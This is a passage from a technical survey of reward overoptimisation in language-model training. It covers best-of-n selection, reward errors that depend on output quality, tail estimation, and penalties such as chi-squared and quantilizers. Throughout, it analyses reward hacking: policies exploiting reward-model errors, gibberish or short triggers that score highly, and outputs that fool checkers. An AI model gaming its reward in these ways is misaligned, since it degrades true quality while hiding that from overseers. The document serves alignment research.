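In simulations with n up to 512, true utility peaked and then fell for t-distributed errors with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Utility that rises up to some n may therefore still fall at larger n.

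Gui and colleagues also stress that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Replacing U with σ(U) removes any heavy tail, but best-of-n still picks the same output. So we can't tell from the distribution of scores whether best-of-n is safe. Its safety depends on whether the very highest-ranked outputs are better than those ranked just below them.

They checked this on 13 reward models and five tasks whose answers a program can verify, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth by score were correct less often than the average response, and all six involved writing code. A measure of how spread out the top scores were did no better than chance at predicting where limiting n would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well as a direct measurement of correctness among the top-ranked responses.

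For three of the reward models, correctness on the coding task was highest with no selection, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 outputs lowered it by 8 to 17 percentage points. Independent errors can't produce this pattern, however heavy their tails. If error is independent of quality, the better of two outputs gets the higher score at least half the time, so choosing the higher-scoring one is never worse on average than a single draw. The errors on these programs must therefore have depended on whether the program was correct. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) showed that with such errors, selection can fail even when all the scores are normally distributed.

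## When the error depends on the quality of the output

Kwa and colleagues' warning about heavy tails holds however error relates to true utility, but much of their reassurance about light tails requires the two to be independent. Theorems 1 and 3, on exploiting policies, and Theorem 2, on light-tailed averages, make no assumption about the relation. Theorem 4, on the best policy under the penalty, and Theorems 5 and 6, on threshold selection, assume independence. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds. In their 2024 forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, they dropped it for the heavy-tailed result and called it the weakest part of their earlier work.

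### Why independence is implausible

If the error is independent of true utility, its distribution is the same at every level of utility, so a reward model is as likely to overrate an excellent answer by five points as a useless one.

When Thomas and Kwa introduced the independence assumption in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), they also gave a reason to doubt it. More complicated plans tend to have larger effects on the world and are also harder to evaluate, so true utility and error both vary more among them. Sometimes the best outputs are the easiest to evaluate, as with a formal proof that a program can check.

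A reviewer commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that proxies usually fail because they behave differently outside the domain that motivated them. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike models of smiling people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal usually reflects its quality, but not if the proposal contains extremely skilful manipulation. The reviewer didn't expect such errors to behave like independent noise.

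With learned reward models, too, the features that earn undeserved reward, such as sentences copied from the source into a summary, affect how good the text is. In reply to similar criticism, one of the post's authors suggested that some features, such as an optimistic tone, might raise a rating without affecting quality much. That makes independence between error and quality a reasonable toy model, but the author expected it to fail in practice. It did fail for the three reward models that made code worse in Gui and colleagues' experiments.

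### More accurate scores for the best outputs

Kwa and colleagues showed with a counterexample that the assumption can't be weakened to require only that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true utility. In the counterexample, true utility V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model therefore makes errors only on middling outputs.

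Suppose we keep only outputs that score above 10. An accurately scored output passes only if its true utility is above 10, which happens about once in 10²³ outputs. A middling output can pass with an error of around 10. That is a five-standard-deviation error, which is far more common. So nearly every selected output is middling, however strict the threshold.

The paper says that average true utility approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but the correct limit is 1. At a threshold of 10, an output with V = 1 needs an error above 9 to pass, and one with V = 0 needs an error above 10, which is about twelve times rarer. Higher thresholds therefore concentrate the selected outputs near V = 1, the top of the noisy range. Their average true utility is 0.36 at a threshold of 5, 0.57 at 10 and 0.96 at 100. If the error had variance 4 at every level of V, the average would be 2.1 at a threshold of 10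 and 20 at 100.

True utility in the example ends above its base average of 0, so this isn't catastrophic Goodhart. But the example shows how much Theorem 6 depends on independence, since making the reward model more accurate on the best outputs removes nearly all the benefit of strict selection. A comment that presented an early version of the example concluded that success with light-tailed errors is fragile, because it requires the reward model to overrate good outputs as much as poor ones.

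A KL penalty has the same weakness. If the error at V = v is normal with mean 0 and variance s²(v), the average of the tilting factor exp(U/β) over the error is

exp( v/β + s²(v)/(2β²) ).

The second term cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 if every output has the same variance. Otherwise, an output with noisy scores gets the same average boost as an accurately scored one whose true utility is s²/(2β) higher. For s² = 4, this bonus is 2 points at β = 1 and 20 points at β = 0.1. As β falls, training therefore increasingly favours outputs with noisy scores over good outputs.

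The table gives the best policy's average true utility when the error has variance 4 for all V, only for V between −1 and 1, or only for V between −3 and −2.

| β | Noise everywhere | Noise only from −1 to 1 | Noise only from −3 to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.49 | 1.64 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.77 | −2.14 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.89 | −2.08 |

In the last column, the reward model scores 98% of the base policy's outputs perfectly, and its errors on the other 2% average zero. True utility first rises almost as fast as it would with a perfect reward, then falls well below its base value. It is 1.64 at a divergence of 2.6 nats, 0.27 at 8.8 nats and −1.9 at 21 nats. These divergences are ordinary for RLHF, and the example has no heavy tails. The same could happen in practice with gibberish, which is poor output that a reward model may score erratically.

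Requiring the same error variance at every level of true utility V wouldn't fix the problem either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example where V is never above zero and −V has an exponential distribution. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every V, but its power-law tail becomes thicker as V falls. As selection becomes stricter, average true utility falls without limit. They conclude that strong selection favours the values of V with the thickest error tails, which may be very bad values.

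### When better outputs have lower errors

Error can also depend on quality through its average, for example if a reward model tends to underrate good outputs and overrate bad ones. Let V and X be jointly normal under the base policy, with mean zero and covariance Cov(V, X). We can write V = kU + W, where k = Cov(V, U)/Var(U) and W is independent of U. Tilting by exp(U/β) leaves W alone and raises the average of U by Var(U)/β. The average of V therefore changes by k·Var(U)/β, which is Cov(V, U)/β. Since U = V + X,

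change in average V = ( Var(V) + Cov(V, X) )/β.

Training therefore lowers true utility whenever Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V). The KL divergence is Var(U)/(2β²). Here are the results for β = 0.5, with standard deviations of 1 for true utility and 2 for the error.

| Correlation of V and X | Change in V | Change in X | Change in U | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
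| 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| −0.75 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, the proxy reward rises by 4 points while true utility falls by 1. Every distribution involved is normal and so has light tails, which shows that light tails don't ensure that training helps. They still limit the damage, because by the square-root law average true utility can't fall by more than 2.8 at a KL divergence of 4 nats.

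This kind of failure should be fairly easy to catch. It requires the error to vary more than true utility and the proxy reward to be negatively correlated with true utility under the base policy. Developers could discover the negative correlation by carefully rating a sample of the base policy's outputs before training. With correlated normal errors, true utility also moves in only one direction, so it can't rise and then fall.

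For other distributions, the covariance can change during training. As long as a best policy exists, its average true utility changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance of V and U under that policy. In the example with noise from −3 to −2, this covariance starts positive and turns negative once overrated bad outputs become common. A good correlation on the base policy's outputs therefore guarantees improvement only in the early part of training. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points to a later theorem that uses this correlation to bound the error, but the theorem requires a limit on the chi-squared divergence instead of KL.

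### Four outcomes of selection

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi study selection by a rising threshold without assuming independence. They distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | Correlation of score and true utility among selected outputs | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum |
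| Weak | any | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | any | falls to its minimum |

By these definitions, catastrophic Goodhart is usually weak, because true utility returns to its base average instead of falling to its minimum.

When V and X are jointly normal and V has the larger variance, they find the benign outcome whatever the covariance. Above a high threshold t, average true utility is approximately

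t·( Var(V) + Cov(V, X) ) / ( Var(V) + Var(X) + 2·Cov(V, X) ).

They conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of outcome when both tails are light. But the restriction on the variances guarantees this result, because it prevents the covariance from falling below −Var(V). Without it, the numerator can be negative. In the last row of the table for correlated normal errors, average true utility above a high threshold t is about −0.25t. In the example with noise only from −3 to −2, the tails are also light, and strict selection drives average true utility towards −2.

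They also report that negative covariance raises the average true utility of the selected outputs. This is right for a fixed threshold but misleading as a comparison of reward models, because negative covariance narrows the spread of scores, so fewer outputs pass the same threshold t. Suppose Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 0.25. Changing the covariance from 0.25 to −0.25 raises average true utility from about 0.71t to about t. But if we keep a fixed share of outputs instead, average true utility is proportional to the correlation between true utility and the score, which falls from 0.94 to 0.87.

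Their heavy-tailed example pairs an exponential true utility V, with mean 1 and minimum 0, with a power-law error that tends to be larger for worse outputs. In one version, when V = v, the chance that the error exceeds x is exp(−v(x³ − 1)) for x above 1. The error therefore exceeds 2 about 0.09% of the time when V = 1 and 93% of the time when V = 0.01. Averaged over all outputs, the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³.

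Strict selection then favours the worst outputs, and average true utility above a high threshold t is about 1/t³. If the error has a 1/x² tail instead, the average is about 1/t². At t = 100 these are one millionth and one ten-thousandth, so true utility approaches its minimum faster with the lighter tail. This again depends on comparing equal thresholds, because only one output in a million scores above 100 with the lighter tail, compared with one in ten thousand with the heavier. If the same share of outputs is kept, average true utility is about equal in the two cases, because changing the exponent raises every error to the same power and leaves their order unchanged.

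Majka and El-Mhamdi's example uses a single constructed relation between error and utility, so it can't establish what heavy-tailed errors do in general. A different relation can reverse the outcome without changing either distribution. Let V again be exponential with mean 1, and let X = exp(V/3). The error still has a 1/x³ tail, but the best outputs now have the largest errors, so ranking outputs by score ranks them perfectly by quality. Among the top one in a million outputs by score, average true utility is 14.8, compared with about 0.000001 in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example.

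### Explaining overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimisation in their RLHF experiments, yet the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Theorem 4 rules out this combination if error is independent of utility and its tail is thinner than exponential. Kwa and colleagues think the discrepancy arises because error depends on utility. When training pushes a policy towards high error, its outputs may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, so high-error outputs would also be worse.

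They list two rival explanations:

- A better search might find heavy-tailed rewards in the open models too.
- OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones don't, in which case Theorem 1 would explain the results directly.

The example with noise from −3 to −2 supports Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation in principle, since a light-tailed error that depends on quality can raise true utility and then ruin it. But a rise followed by a fall isn't enough to identify the cause, because independent heavy-tailed errors can produce the same curve under selection, as their own best-of-n simulations showed. A fall in true utility below the base policy's would be stronger evidence of dependence, because independent errors can't cause that under selection or at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

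One forum commenter on the 2023 post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reached a similar view without experiments. The commenter thought dependence was a much more likely cause of catastrophic Goodhart than independent errors with heavy tails. One of the post's authors agreed that failures where strong optimisation for one goal damages another were probably more important overall. The author said they had studied independent errors because others had already formalised those failures, and because it was more interesting that bad outcomes were possible even with independence.

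If dependence is the cause, reducing the size of extreme errors won't be enough. Kwa and colleagues suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that an output with a large error is no worse than any other. They don't propose a way to build one, and they say researchers still need to find out why high-error outputs are worse.

### Competition for limited resources

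*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers one possible reason why the error would depend on the quality of the output. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and all of them draw on the same limited resources. An optimiser improves the attributes in the proxy by taking resources from the rest.

Their main example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system keeps the two attributes in each pair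 equal.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True utility | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | −14 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Proxy maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

True utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. The error is minus the sum of the omitted attributes, so it never exceeds zero and has no upper tail. It rises only because those attributes, which people value, decline.

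The loss is limited in this example, but under their general theorem it can be arbitrarily large. The theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction is either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to every attribute, plus some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this. Under this assumption, if a fixed proxy omits an attribute that can fall far enough, any optimisation algorithm that eventually maximises the proxy will eventually push true utility below any chosen level.

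Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is to have the optimiser keep the omitted attributes exactly constant, in which case a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true utility does. A KL penalty is at best a crude version of this, because it penalises any change in the output distribution, even one that affects nothing the reward omits. The second is to revise the proxy regularly, so that it always covers the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds the most utility. This works if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Collecting new comparisons during RLHF applies the same idea.

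The weak point is the assumption that every improvement makes something else worse. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that this excludes improvements with no downside, and finds the main theorem unsurprising and perhaps misleading for that reason. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also noted a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings, though they found the work interesting and novel.

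For a language model, the assumption is probably wrong early in training and more plausible later. A base policy that rambles and makes mistakes can become clearer and more accurate at the same time. Once training has made most of those improvements, an answer of limited length may have to drop useful content to make room for whatever the reward model overrates.

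## Whether real reward errors have heavy tails

Catastrophic Goodhart requires the proxy reward to have a heavy upper tail under the base policy. The reward models that researchers have sampled so far look light-tailed on ordinary text. But sampling only captures what the base policy writes fairly often, and these measurements cover models that score single responses, not agents whose rewards add up over many steps.

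### How to measure a tail

A heavy tail can be obvious in a large sample. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) plots 10,000 draws from a normal distribution beside 10,000 from a power law whose chance of exceeding x falls roughly as 1/x^1.5. The normal draws span about 10, while the largest power-law draws are around 400. Milder heavy tails are harder to recognise, and statisticians commonly use two tools to detect them.

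A quantile plot sorts the scores and plots each against the value a reference distribution would have at the same rank. If the reference fits, the points lie on a straight line. The exponential distribution is a useful reference because it marks the boundary between light and heavy tails. An exponential score rises by the same amount each time we look at outputs ten times rarer. A normal score rises by less each time, which bends its plot down, while a heavy-tailed score rises by more, which bends its plot up.

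The Hill estimator uses only the k highest scores. It divides each of them by the next score down, x₍k+1₎, and averages the logarithms:

H = (1/k) · Σ log( x₍i₎ / x₍k+1₎ ), summed over the k highest scores.

As the cut-off rises, H settles near 1/a if the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x^a, and approaches zero if the tail is thinner than any power law. For each distribution, the table shows the scores exceeded at three frequencies and the value of H that a very large sample would give at two cut-offs.

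| Chance of exceeding x | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | H, top 1% | H, top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| exp(−x) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| exp(−√x) | 21 | 48 | 85 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Lognormal | 10 | 22 | 41 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 1/x³ | 4.6 | 10 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The distributions in the last three rows are all heavy-tailed, but H stays steady only for the power law. The limiting value of H, called the tail index, is zero for the lognormal and for exp(−√x), as it is for the normal. An index near zero therefore rules out power laws but not milder heavy tails, which Theorem 1 also covers.

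*Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that a small k restricts the estimate to the true tail but makes it noisy, while a large k includes ordinary scores that don't follow a power law. Researchers therefore plot H for many values of k and look for a range where H is roughly constant.

H depends on where zero lies, but the zero of a reward model's scores is arbitrary because the model is trained only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score in the normal example lowers H for the top 1% from 0.13 to 0.03, and subtracting 1 raises it to 0.21. H is also positive for every sample of distinct positive scores, so a positive value is not evidence of a heavy tail.

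*Best-of-Tails* adapts the estimator to rewards r between 0 and 1 by applying it to 1/(1 − r), which grows without limit as r approaches 1. The result measures how densely scores cluster near the maximum. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 get an index of 1, the same as a 1/x power law, even though a policy has no extreme rewards to exploit when rewards can't exceed 1.

### False alarms

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily tail estimates mislead. He had four language models complete up to 30,000 prompts each, scored the completions with a toxicity classifier, and fitted a standard tail distribution to the highest scores. Three apparent findings turned out to be false:

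- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.
- The classifier's probabilities had tail indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would be very heavy. After Zhou converted each probability p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), the indices were between −0.18 and 0.
- At one of five cut-offs, two models had clearly different indices. The difference disappeared at neighbouring cut-offs.

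Zhou attributes the second false alarm to the upper limit of 1 on probabilities. The low end of the scale probably contributes too. Most completions had a tiny probability of being toxic, and a tiny probability is nearly e raised to its logit, so normally distributed logits produce roughly lognormal probabilities. Catastrophic Goodhart depends on the tails of the reward on the scale that training maximises. Training on these probabilities would mean a bounded reward, while training on the logits would mean a reward that looks light-tailed.

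According to Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two indices near zero takes about 1,570 scores above the cut-off in each sample. If the cut-off is the top 5%, each sample needs about 31,400 outputs.

### What scores can't reveal about errors

These tools measure the proxy reward U, but Corollary 1 of Kwa and colleagues is about the error X. They argue that a light-tailed U strongly suggests a light-tailed X. U could also be light-tailed if X and the true utility V were both heavy-tailed and cancelled out, but they don't expect this in practice.

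Heavy-tailed errors may be less unusual on very harmful outputs. Suppose a few outputs are disastrous, so that V has a heavy lower tail, but the reward model gives them only moderately low scores. The error X = U − V is then enormous on those outputs, while the distribution of U looks ordinary. As a result, a small KL divergence is no longer guaranteed to limit the rise in average error. These errors don't create the exploits of Theorem 1, however, because those need high scores.

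Sampling also misses rare outputs. If none of 16,000 sampled outputs contains an exploit, the base policy could still produce one as often as about once in 5,300 outputs, at the 95% confidence level. The exploits that do the most damage while adding the least KL divergence can be as rare as one in a billion outputs.

A length limit on outputs gives rewards a maximum, so the term "heavy-tailed" can describe their distribution only up to that maximum. A sample can test that description only over the range of rewards it contains.

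### The 2024 experiments

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard reward model benchmark. The smaller was an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the larger was Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 outputs of up to 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat, each continuing five random tokens.

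| Reward model | Texts | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Close to normal |
| Starling 7B | Llama outputs | Close to normal, with a left skew; the exponential plot bends down and H never settles |
| Starling 7B | Random tokens | Heavier than normal; H is about 0.20 among the highest scores but fluctuates lower down; the exponential plot has one outlier |

The last row is ambiguous. An index of 0.20 would mean a tail that falls as 1/x⁵, but the top 1% of a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 gives nearly the same index. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama outputs, because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than a source of random tokens.

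That is reasonable, but five random tokens are a poor substitute for a user's request. The experiment also pooled outputs from different starting points. The exploits of Theorem 3 work even if the error is heavy-tailed on only one prompt in a thousand, but a pooled sample of 16,000 would contain only about 16 outputs from such prompts.

Kwa and colleagues also ran a gradient-guided search for 133-token sequences that Starling scored highly, to reach scores that sampling would miss. The highest-scoring sequence has a surprisal of about 1,340 nats under Llama, so a policy that writes it 1% of the time has a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, as calculated earlier.

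The printed scores give a gain in average reward of 0.019, but the paper's total is 0.0257. That total follows if Llama's average score is −0.3329 and the formula is missing the minus sign. The printed formula for the divergence also has a sign error, which would make the divergence negative.

Comparing this policy with exponential tilting shows how large the reward would have to be to matter. If rewards are normal, tilting raises the average by √(2 × 13.35) = 5.2 standard deviations for the same 13.35 nats. To match that while appearing in only 1% of outputs, the sequence would have to score about 517 standard deviations above the average. A policy that always wrote the sequence would have a divergence of 1,340 nats, and the sequence would still have to score 52 standard deviations above the average to match tilting at that divergence. The actual sequence scored only 2.57 points above the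 average.

Most of the penalty comes from the length of the sequence. Its surprisal is about 10 nats per token, which means Llama gives each token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 24,000. A ten-token trigger with the same surprisal per token, followed by ordinary text, would have a surprisal of only 101 nats. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of about 10 points would offset the trigger's penalty, whereas the full sequence needs a lead of about 134. Short triggers are therefore a more plausible danger than long strings of nonsense.

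Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

### Newer reward models

Later measurements on ordinary outputs mostly agree with the 2024 results. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, studied Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent family of reward models. They took partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, had a small Llama model complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the completions. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. They analysed each partial solution separately, so pooling doesn't affect the result. But the result covers only 5,000 completions per partial solution and a narrow kind of text.

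Researchers can observe reward errors directly on problems with checkable answers. If only correctness counts, all wrong answers to a problem have the same true utility, so any variation in their scores is variation in the error. Yano and colleagues used mathematics and programming problems and had six highly ranked reward models score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model.

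In a check of one combination of problem set and language model, the scores fit the families of distributions that extreme-value theory uses for maxima reasonably well. This doesn't settle how heavy the tails are, because those families include bounded, light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions.

Their comparison of right and wrong answers is more informative. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. If both sets of scores are normal and wrong answers vary more, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one when the number of samples is around

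n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. With a two-point lead for correct answers and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 3,000. If the second standard deviation is 1.25, n* is about 80 trillion. For best-of-n, a modest difference in spread can therefore matter a great deal even if no tail is heavy.

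Zhang, Li and colleagues, who proposed the tail-aware bounds, also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. They had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially for their main training experiments.

### High scores found by search

A reward model can give bad text a high score even when its scores on sampled text have light tails. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that optimised gibberish could average +43.78 from a reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, compared with +17.48 for GPT-5's answers. The model belongs to the same Skywork-Reward-V2 family whose sampled scores had normal upper tails.

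The two findings are compatible because a tail describes how often scores occur under the base policy, and a search can reach texts that the base policy almost never produces. Uniformly random tokens averaged −3.42, so high scores are rare even among nonsense. Any single score is consistent with a light tail if texts with that score are rare enough. For example, a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 exceeds 43.78 about once in 200 trillion draws.

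The search also used no KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained with one would produce the gibberish. The gibberish scores 26.3 points higher than the GPT-5 answers. At β = 0.1, that lead would offset the penalty on 263 nats of extra surprisal, or about 26 tokens at 10 nats each. To find out whether a penalised policy would adopt such texts, researchers would need to measure the texts' surprisal under a realistic base policy and estimate how many similar texts score as highly.

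Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a related attack with a KL penalty and found that the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. But those rewards came from the policy being trained, whereas the theorems concern the base policy. A policy that has partly learned an exploit produces a mixture of ordinary and very high scores, which can look heavy-tailed compared with a normal distribution even if no score is above 45. A tail heavier than a normal distribution's may also still be light, because a heavy tail must decay more slowly than any exponential.

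The design of most reward models also limits how high a score a search can find. The score is a linear function of the network's final layer, and Llama-type networks rescale that layer to a standard size. The weights therefore set a maximum score, though it may be far above any score in a sample.

### Rewards that don't come from a reward model

Many current training runs use rewards with much lower maximums. A program that checks an answer gives 0 or 1, and a judge that scores a fixed list of criteria gives a total with a known maximum. With a reward between 0 and 1, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats can raise its average reward by at most 0.27, so the low-divergence exploits of Theorem 1 are impossible.

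A policy can still game a bounded reward completely. Suppose the base policy never passes a check honestly but fools it once in a million outputs. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy cheats in 2.2% of its outputs. With β = 0.05, it cheats in 99.8%. A large enough β prevents this kind of cheating, but no β removes the incentive to exploit a heavy-tailed reward. Many runs with checkable rewards have dropped the penalty, so they lack this protection.

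Kwa and colleagues expect that future rewards may be heavier-tailed, because heavy tails are common in the real world. They give the example of an agent that trades shares and receives its profit as reward. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and limiting the reward to a fixed range would remove the agent's incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

The example is weaker than it looks, because much of the variation in returns is luck. A policy can't control which trades turn out well, so the relevant distribution is that of average profit across the plans it could follow. That distribution might also be heavy-tailed, especially if the agent decides how much to borrow and stake. Some of the tail may be true utility rather than error, since a very profitable plan may be very good for the owner. The tail is dangerous if the largest measured profits come from fraud, accounting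 errors or harm to others.

Rewards that add up over a long task could also produce heavy tails. In the racing game where an agent scored highly without finishing the course, no single step needed an extreme reward. Suppose an agent earns one point each time it repeats some action. If it always has a 90% chance of continuing, it reaches 100 repeats once in 38,000 attempts, and the total has an exponential tail. But if the chance of continuing differs between situations and is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agent reaches n repeats with probability 1/(n + 1), so the total has a power-law tail. It reaches 100 repeats once in 101 attempts and 1,000 repeats once in 1,001.

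A limit on the number of steps caps such totals, but long-running agents may have very high limits. Unbounded totals seem a more likely source of heavy-tailed rewards than today's learned reward models. Developers could look for heavy tails by plotting the base policy's total rewards before training.

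## Penalties and rewards that withstand heavy tails

A developer who suspects that a reward has a heavy tail can bound the reward or replace the KL penalty with one that more heavily penalizes large increases in an output's probability. Both changes block the exploits of Theorem 1, in which a tiny KL divergence allows an enormous average reward, but they don't ensure that true utility rises and can hold back real improvements.

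### Penalising large probability ratios

Let w = π/π0 be the ratio of an output's new probability to its base probability. KL divergence is the average of log w over the new policy's outputs. The chi-squared divergence uses the average of w itself:

χ²(π‖π0) = E_π[w] − 1 = E_π0[w²] − 1.

Suppose an output has become ten million times as probable as it was. Each sample of it from the policy counts as 16 in the KL average and as ten million in the chi-squared average.

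The Rényi divergence of order a, for a above 1, is

D_a(π‖π0) = log E_π0[w^a] / (a − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order a approaches KL as a approaches 1, and it never decreases as a increases. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), so a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base policy must have a chi-squared divergence of at least e¹⁰ − 1, or about 22,000. As a goes to infinity, the Rényi divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio w.

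A developer can also cap the ratio directly, so that no output becomes more than B times as probable as before. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed doing this with a quantilizer, which ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy reward and draws at random from the top 1/B of them. This is threshold selection that keeps a fixed share of outputs.

In the earlier example, the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The policies of Theorem 1 raise the chance of scoring above t to 10/t, which adds about 15 points to the average reward.

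| Threshold t | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 10⁴ | 10⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 10⁵ | 10⁷ |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ | 10¹³ |

Making the exploit rarer and more extreme lowers the KL divergence but raises the other two measures. With a chi-squared penalty, training doesn't push the policy towards exploits that are almost impossible to notice.

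### How much reward each limit allows

For any quantity Y with standard deviation σ under the base policy, the change in its average is E_π0[(w − 1)(Y − E_π0[Y])]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

E_π[Y] − E_π0[Y] ≤ σ√χ².

This bound needs only a finite variance. The 1/x³ reward has a standard deviation of 0.87. At a chi-squared divergence of 0.0003, its average can therefore rise by at most 0.015, whereas a KL divergence of the same size allowed a rise of 15.

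The penalised objective E[U] − β·χ² can therefore exceed its base value by at most σ²/(4β). With a KL penalty and a heavy-tailed reward, the objective has no upper bound at any β.

A chi-squared penalty fails when the reward's variance is infinite. Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5. Its mean is 3, and rewards above t average 3t. At t = 10⁸, raising the chance of exceeding t from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷ adds 30 points to the average reward, but the chi-squared divergence is about (10⁻⁷)²/10⁻¹² = 0.01. At a larger t, the same gain requires an even smaller divergence.

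Higher Rényi orders cope with heavier tails. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

E_π[|Y|] ≤ exp( (a − 1)·D_a/a ) · ( E_π0[|Y|^b] )^(1/b), where b = a/(a − 1).

The bound is finite if Y has a finite moment of order b. Applying the same inequality to w − 1 shows that the gain also goes to zero as the divergence does. If that moment is infinite, some policies have arbitrarily high averages at arbitrarily small divergence, as under KL. Which orders work therefore depends on how heavy the tail is.

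| Chance of exceeding x | Rényi orders that limit the average |
|---|---|
| Lognormal or exp(−√x) | any order above 1 |
| 1/x³ | above 1.5 |
| 1/x² | above 2 |
| 1/x^1.5 | above 3 |
| 1/x^1.1 | above 11 |

Among members of the family of order 1 and above, only KL fails for the milder heavy tails in the first row. But a developer who has only a sample of scores can't be sure which row applies.

Capping the ratio at B corresponds to infinite order and limits the average reward as long as the base model's mean reward is finite. The highest average reward possible under the cap is the average over the top 1/B of base outputs, which a quantilizer achieves. For the 1/x³ reward, that average is 1.5 times the cube root of B, or 15 when B = 1,000.

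The cap also limits harm. For any nonnegative harm H, the average under the new policy is at most B times the average under the base policy, regardless of how H affects the proxy reward. Chi-squared gives a similar guarantee. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound also applies to −V, so true utility can fall by at most its standard deviation times √χ².

### What the penalties cost

The table compares the penalties when the reward is perfect and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Each limit is just high enough to let a policy sample evenly from the best one in a thousand of the base policy's outputs. The last column shows how often a policy within the limit could produce an output that the base policy produces once in a million samples.

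| Limit | Largest gain in reward | Highest frequency of the rare output |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 6.9 nats | 3.72 | 55% |
| Chi-squared of 999 | 3.44 | 3.2% |
| Ratio of 1,000 | 3.37 | 0.1% |

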